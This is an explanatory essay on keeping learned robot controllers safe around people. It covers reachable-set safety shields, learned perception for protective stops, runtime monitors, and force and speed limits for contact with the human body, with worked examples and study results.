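Zheng and colleagues describe the general pattern, called a Simplex architecture. A learned controller normally runs the machine because it performs well. When a monitor detects danger, a second controller that is simple enough for engineers to verify takes over.

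In a robot cell, the second controller can be little more than the conventional safety function described in TR 5469, such as a certified laser scanner that stops the arm regardless of how the learned program moves it. The stop rule is a partial specification of the cell because it does not specify which block goes where.

A robot can be kept safe without correct models only if the learned component cannot influence the protective stop. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* describes a study in which a camera and a learned program recorded where people stood in two working cells over several shifts. Software used these recordings to propose a different protective field, which a safety engineer reviewed. The existing scanner continued to trigger the stop. If the camera had overlooked half the workers, the proposal would have been less useful,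 but the proposed field would still have had to satisfy the distance formula. The companies would not have allowed the camera into their cells if it could have affected the stop.

A fixed field suits cells where people usually stay away from the arm. In the sorting cell, the operator's hands are at the belt all day, so with a fixed field the arm would hardly ever move. For the arm to work closer to people, the controller has to track their positions and continually recalculate the danger.

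### One step of a reachable-set check

A reachable set contains all positions that a person or robot could occupy within a given time under stated limits of motion. A controller can use reachable sets to check each small movement of the arm in advance:

1. Measure where the person is and allow for the measurement error.
2. Plan the arm's next short movement, followed by full braking to a standstill.
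3. Calculate all the space the arm will pass through until it has stopped.
4. Calculate all the space the person could get to in that time, moving in any direction at an assumed top speed.
5. If the two regions do not overlap, make the short movement. If they do, brake as planned in the previous check.

If $O_r$ is the space the arm may occupy until it stops at time $t_s$, and $O_h$ is the space the person may occupy, the condition is

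$$O_h([0, t_s]) \cap O_r([0, t_s]) = \varnothing$$

Suppose the arm moves along a line from position 0 at 1.0 m/s towards a hand that the sensor measures at 1.00 m. The sensor error is at most 0.05 m, so the hand could be as close as 0.95 m. As in the 1.15 m example, the planned movement lasts 0.1 s and braking takes another 0.3 s. The arm would travel 0.10 m during the movement and 0.15 m while braking, stopping at 0.25 m. In the same 0.4 s, a hand moving at 1.6 m/s could cover 0.64 m and reach 0.31 m. The regions that the arm and hand could occupy are therefore 6 cm apart, so the controller allows the movement.

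The hand does approach, though only at 1.0 m/s, and the controller checks again 0.1 s later:

| | First check | Second check |
|---|---|---|
| Arm's position | 0 m | 0.10 m |
| Arm's resting position if it makes the next movement | 0.25 m | 0.35 m |
| Hand's measured position | 1.00 m | 0.90 m |
| Closest the hand could get before the arm rests | 0.31 m | 0.21 m |
| Decision | Move | Brake, and stop at 0.25 m |

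The braking in the last row is safe because the first check already covered it. Every movement the controller allows comes with a verified way to stop, so by induction, an arm that starts at rest always has a safe way to stop. This proof does not depend on why the arm is moving, so it holds however unreliable the program that chooses the movements is.

### What Althoff's group proved and measured

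Matthias Althoff's group at the Technical University of Munich has developed this method for robot arms, using a tool called SaRA to calculate the reachable sets. Thumm and Althoff (2022), in *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, applied it to a program that learns by trial and error. They prove that the arm will have stopped completely before any collision with a person, under these assumptions:

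- No joint of the person's body moves faster than 2 m/s.
- The sensors locate all the joints within a known error.
- The arm follows its planned path exactly. (Later versions allow a known error.)

Under this guarantee, a person can still walk into a stationary arm. The guarantee also assumes that stopping the arm is safe, which is reasonable unless the arm has already trapped someone's hand.

In the experiments, the learned program chose a new target for the arm every 0.2 s, and the safety shield checked the motion every 4 ms. Each check took 0.5 ms on average. The arm hit the simulated person dangerously in about 20% of attempts without the shield and in none with it. It reached its target in about 65% of attempts either way. In another 10%, the simulated person walked into the stationary arm, and the rest ran out of time, mostly because the person was blocking the way.

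The shield also helped the program learn in a second task, in which the shortest path led through the person. The unshielded program still collided with the person in about a quarter of attempts late in training and never learned to get past. The shielded program learned to move around the person, presumably because a dangerous movement no longer ended the attempt.

The absence of collisions is weaker evidence than the proof, because all the attempts used the same recording of someone walking to a table and using a wrench, with small changes in position and starting time. The experiment confirms that the software does what it should when its assumptions hold, but it doesn't test the assumptions.

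A learned program can also adapt to its shield. *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) changed the program's chosen actions so that the arm moved away from the person's reachable set. On a real arm, this made the motion smoother and reduced interventions.

### What stopping costs

The group measured the loss of productivity in a later study, *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024). They recorded six people doing five tasks, such as stacking blocks and driving in screws, for three minutes each within the robot's workspace. They then simulated how much of a pick-and-place routine the arm would have completed beside these people under various safety rules, compared with an arm that did not react to people.

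An arm that stopped whenever any part of the body was within 1.17 m of its base completed 6.8%. One that never exceeded 0.25 m/s completed 38.5%, and one that used reachable sets to stop as late as possible completed 59.2%. The robot had been stationary during the recordings, so the people had no robot motion to react to. But when the researchers repeated the tasks beside a moving arm, the reachable-set method completed a similar 55.9%.

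Better information about the person recovers much of the lost work, but an arm that has to stop before every possible contact still loses about 40% of its work. That figure applies to very close collaboration, where people work at the same table as the arm. In cells where people mostly pass by, the loss depends more on how often they trigger the stop.

*Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* examines this second situation. A large protective field lets the arm move fast but stops it for people who are walking past. A small field causes fewer stops but requires a slower arm or harder braking. In the 1.15 m example, a field 17% smaller would limit the arm to about 0.77 m/s with the same brakes. The researchers therefore replayed the recorded movements against several permissible fields, counted the stops each would have caused, and chose the field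 with the least total lost time.

For one cell, this reduced the safety distance from 1.744 m to 1.435 m, also about 17%. Productivity rose by an average of 9% across the two cells. That is a useful gain for a change that doesn't alter the safety function's logic. However, two cells are a small sample, and the companies' confidentiality agreements prevent the researchers from publishing all the data.

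No other company agreed to take part. Changing an approved cell means a new risk assessment, and in a survey of German integrators that the paper cites, only 32% thought a data-supported reassessment of a running cell was worthwhile. In the same survey, 75% said that safety standards limit what collaborative robots can achieve. Integrators apparently find the worst-case rules expensive, but less so than changing an approved cell.

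### The speed limit is also a model

The reachable-set check replaces a detailed operator model with a single number, the assumed maximum speed of any part of the operator's body. The check remains valid whether the operator is tired, distracted or clearing a jam, as long as no part of the body exceeds that speed. This removes most of the guesswork about human behaviour, but the number has to come from observing people.

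Althoff's group has assumed two different hand speeds, 2.0 m/s in Thumm and Althoff (2022) and 1.6 m/s in Thumm et al. (2024). Both papers cite the 2010 edition of ISO 13855. The difference changes the result of the first check above. At 2.0 m/s, the hand could get to 0.15 m before the arm came to rest at 0.25 m, so the controller would have to refuse the movement. If the controller assumed 1.6 m/s but the hand moved at 2.0 m/s, the hand and arm could meet while the arm was still moving at 0.16 m/s.

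*Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (2026) uses Human3.6M's recordings of everyday movements to check how often a person's joints leave the region predicted from a top speed of 2.0 m/s. They did so in only five cases in a million, but the researchers had first removed all test data in which someone exceeded 2.0 m/s. The remaining misses must therefore come from errors in locating the person, and the experiment does not measure how often people exceed that speed.

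An integrator could test the assumed limit on hand speed fairly easily by measuring many operators, including during jams and when they are startled, and publishing the fastest speed. A single faster hand would disprove the limit, whereas a flaw in a learned motion predictor can be hard to identify. The integrator could also add a margin to the limit. By the distance formula, each extra 0.1 m/s adds 4 cm to the 1.15 m in the example.

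The robot's behaviour can affect how fast people move. *Expectable Motion Unit* (2021) describes a controller that slows the arm when a person is less than 30 cm away, to keep involuntary movements below 15%. This reduces the risk that the arm startles someone into moving suddenly, but it can't establish a top speed for people's movements.

### When the sensing is learned again

The reachable-set method recovers lost work by using more detailed sensor data. Thumm and colleagues used a laboratory motion-tracking system to follow individual body parts. A laser scanner could supply a rougher position, but the arm would then have to stay further from the person. Factories would prefer ordinary cameras, but locating a person in camera images would again require a learned component.

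Kim, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) describe a factory robot whose safety stop depends on a neural network in *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing*. Their company, the Korean robot maker Neuromeka, put the two-armed robot on its own production line, without a fence, to insert and solder the cables of electric motors. A laser sensor measures the surroundings in three dimensions, and the network uses the measurements to determine which parts of the space contain obstacles. The robot slows down if it detects something in an outer zone and stops if the object is in an inner one. The network looks for any foreign object, so nobody has to define a person, but whether it finds the object still depends on its training.

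The robot made 108 motors in 5 hours and 10 minutes. It took 159 seconds per motor, excluding safety pauses, compared with 141 seconds for experienced workers. This is impressive as a production trial but provides little evidence about safety, because a worker had to approach only about 20 to 25 times, once every 12 to 15 minutes, to load or remove parts. Even if the network detected the worker every time, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate would be roughly 12% per approach.

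*Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* attempts a much stronger guarantee. A learned program locates 13 of a person's joints in camera images, and another predicts where they will be over the next 0.4 s. Statistical prediction regions replace the person's worst-case reachable set. Their median volume is 0.090 m³, compared with 0.686 m³ for worst-case regions based on a speed of 2.0 m/s, so the arm can work closer to the person.

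To estimate how often this would fail dangerously, the researchers took the 436 predictions that had missed at least one joint and replayed them at random positions around a simulated arm, 265 billion times in total. Four replays ended in a dangerous contact. From this they calculated an upper bound of $9.5 \times 10^{-7}$ dangerous failures per hour with 99.999% confidence, just inside the limit for performance level d.

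The bound is valid only for the simulated situation, in which the person is in the robot's path for 2.3 minutes per hour. If the risk grows in proportion to that time, an operator who stayed there for the whole hour would face about 26 times the rate, or $2.5 \times 10^{-5}$, which would exceed even the limit for level b. All the test movements came from one person, so the 99.999% is weak evidence about other people.

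The researchers call the failure rate necessary but not sufficient for level d. ISO 13849-1 also has requirements for the structure of the control system. Their system has only one channel and no backup hardware, so it cannot by itself meet a fault-tolerant category such as Category 3. In their trials with a real arm, the robot always stopped before the operator could reach it, but they do not report the number of trials.

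### Monitors for bad outputs and unfamiliar inputs

A runtime monitor is a program that checks a learned component while the robot is working. It can do this by comparing each output with a partial specification. For its real-world trials, the camera system above includes a simple rule of this kind, which rejects a body position if the measured depth differs from the median depth by more than 0.8 m. The rule would reject a wrist position on the wall behind the operator, but it would miss an error of 30 cm, which is easily enough to cause a collision.

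Other monitors check for inputs that differ from the training data, because a network's answers are less trustworthy on such inputs. The camera system has two, one for images and one for sequences of body positions. The image monitor gave a random tiger picture a higher warning score than a random familiar image 99.8% of the time. The sequence monitor scored 98.6% at recognising movements whose frames the researchers had shuffled.

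These tests are too easy to show how well the monitors would work in a factory, where an ordinary-looking image of a gloved hand is a greater concern than a picture of a tiger. The monitors did much worse on the actual prediction failures. Filtering out the inputs they flagged removed only 2 of the 436 failures. The monitors measure whether an input is unfamiliar, and most of the failures evidently occurred on inputs that looked familiar.

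False alarms are a problem too. The researchers set the thresholds so that each monitor would reject about 10% of familiar inputs. At 25 frames a second, that is two or three false alarms a second from each. The motion predictor also needs 50 valid frames in a row. If a monitor rejected just 5% of frames independently, there would be an alarm in

$$1 - 0.95^{50} \approx 92\%$$

of these sequences. The arm would hardly move if it had to stop each time.

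The system therefore fills a rejected frame with the position it had predicted earlier, and accepts new predictions again after three valid frames. In tests, this reduced the share of unusable input sequences from 16.6% to 12.6%. Both figures are far below 92%, which suggests that alarms tend to occur in consecutive frames, as a detector's misses do. The average prediction error rose by only 1.9%. But the statistical guarantee does not cover reused predictions, so the robot keeps moving on weaker evidence when its monitor has raised an alarm.

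Zheng and colleagues want a component to report "unknown" when its assumptions no longer hold, instead of presenting a doubtful answer as fact. A robot arm can respond to such a report more easily than an aircraft can, because it can usually stop. This makes monitors worth having, but the measured failures show that an integrator can't treat the absence of a warning as evidence that the detector is right.

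### When contact is part of the job

A robot can't keep a safe distance from someone while handing them a tool, so *Human-Robot Gym* (2023), a set of simulated tasks for learned robot programs, gives the SaRA shield a second mode for handovers. This mode slows the arm to 5 mm/s before it touches the person. At that speed the arm takes 20 seconds to move 10 cm, so the person has to do most of the reaching.

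To allow faster contact, an integrator has to know how hard a robot may hit someone. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, explain how the robot standards turn a force limit into a speed limit. They treat the collision as two masses with a spring between them. The mass $m_R$ represents the part of the robot that takes part in the impact, $m_H$ the part of the person, and the spring the body tissue, with stiffness $k$. As the tissue compresses, the two masses approach a common speed. The kinetic energy lost in the process is then stored in the tissue. If $F_{\max}$ is the highest permissible force, the energy must satisfy

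$$\frac{1}{2}\,\frac{m_R m_H}{m_R + m_H}\,v^2 \;\le\; \frac{F_{\max}^2}{2k}$$

where $v$ is the speed at which the robot and the body part approach each other. A trapped hand can't move away, so it behaves as if $m_H$ were infinite, and the fraction on the left becomes $m_R$.

The table applies this formula to energy limits that Thumm and colleagues use, with their arm's effective mass of 4.26 kg and a hand of 0.6 kg.

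| Contact | Energy limit (J) | Highest speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Blunt part hits a hand that can move away | 0.49 | 1.37 |
| Blunt part traps a hand | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Blunt part traps the head, touching the face | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| Sharp edge traps a hand | 0.02 | 0.10 |

The permissible speed varies by a factor of about fourteen, so the controller has to determine which body part is in the way, whether it could become trapped and what the robot is holding. If it relies on a camera for this and mistakes a face for a hand, it could set a dangerous speed. The alternative is to always use the lowest permissible speed.

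Allowing contact makes the robot far more productive. Thumm and colleagues' full method calculates whether a person could be trapped and sets the energy limits accordingly. The arm completed 92.6% of its routine, compared with 59.2% when it had to stop before contact. Without distinguishing trapped from free contact, it completed 82.3%. The last two figures are for a blunt gripper, for which the paper lists the same energy limits for trapped and free contact, so different limits can't explain the improvement.

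The researchers also drove the arm into a force sensor, taking five measurements for each of 20 combinations of tool shape and body part. No measurement exceeded the limit. They had entered the position of the simulated body part by hand, so these tests checked the speed control but not the sensing.

The contact guarantee also assumes that people don't move into a hurtful contact themselves, so the approach speed never exceeds the robot's own speed. Stopping in time doesn't require this assumption. If a hand moves at 1.0 m/s towards an arm travelling at the permitted 1.37 m/s, the impact has about three times the permissible energy. Operators could easily do this by accident when reaching for a block.

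### Where the force limits come from

The limits for blunt contact are based largely on experiments at the University of Mainz, where researchers pressed on 29 parts of the body in 100 healthy adults until the pressure began to hurt. Zanella and colleagues point out that this pressure was slow and sustained. For impacts shorter than half a second, ISO/TS 15066 permits at least twice the force, because tissue tolerates brief loads better. It also states that its data were limited and that new studies might change the values. The 2025 robot standard nevertheless includes the same methods for limiting contact.

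Pain is a cautious criterion because it usually begins well before injury, but an average healthy volunteer may not represent an older worker or one with an injured hand. The conversion to speed adds further uncertainty. The standard estimates the robot's effective mass as half the mass of its moving parts plus the load. Zanella and colleagues report that this estimate is often too cautious but can be too low in some arm positions, which would make the permitted speed too high. For a given pressure limit, halving the contact area halves the permissible force and therefore the speed, so a new gripper can invalidate an earlier calculation.

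The evidence is weaker for sharp tools. Thumm and colleagues cite laboratory tests in which the standard's limits were too high to prevent skin damage when a sharp edge trapped the tissue. They therefore use much lower limits, based on the assumption that human skin behaves like the skin of animal dewclaws. A force limit would not be enough for a soldering iron like the one on Neuromeka's robot, because the tip can burn someone without pressing hard.

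Injury data are still easier to reuse than images of hands, because the resistance of a forearm does not depend on the lamp above the belt. Researchers can measure it once for many robot cells and improve the figures as new experiments appear. Newer studies that Zanella and colleagues cite have begun to do this with real impacts, and they distinguish the onset of pain from the most that people can tolerate. An integrator who uses their results has to choose which threshold the robot must respect and what share of people it should protect.
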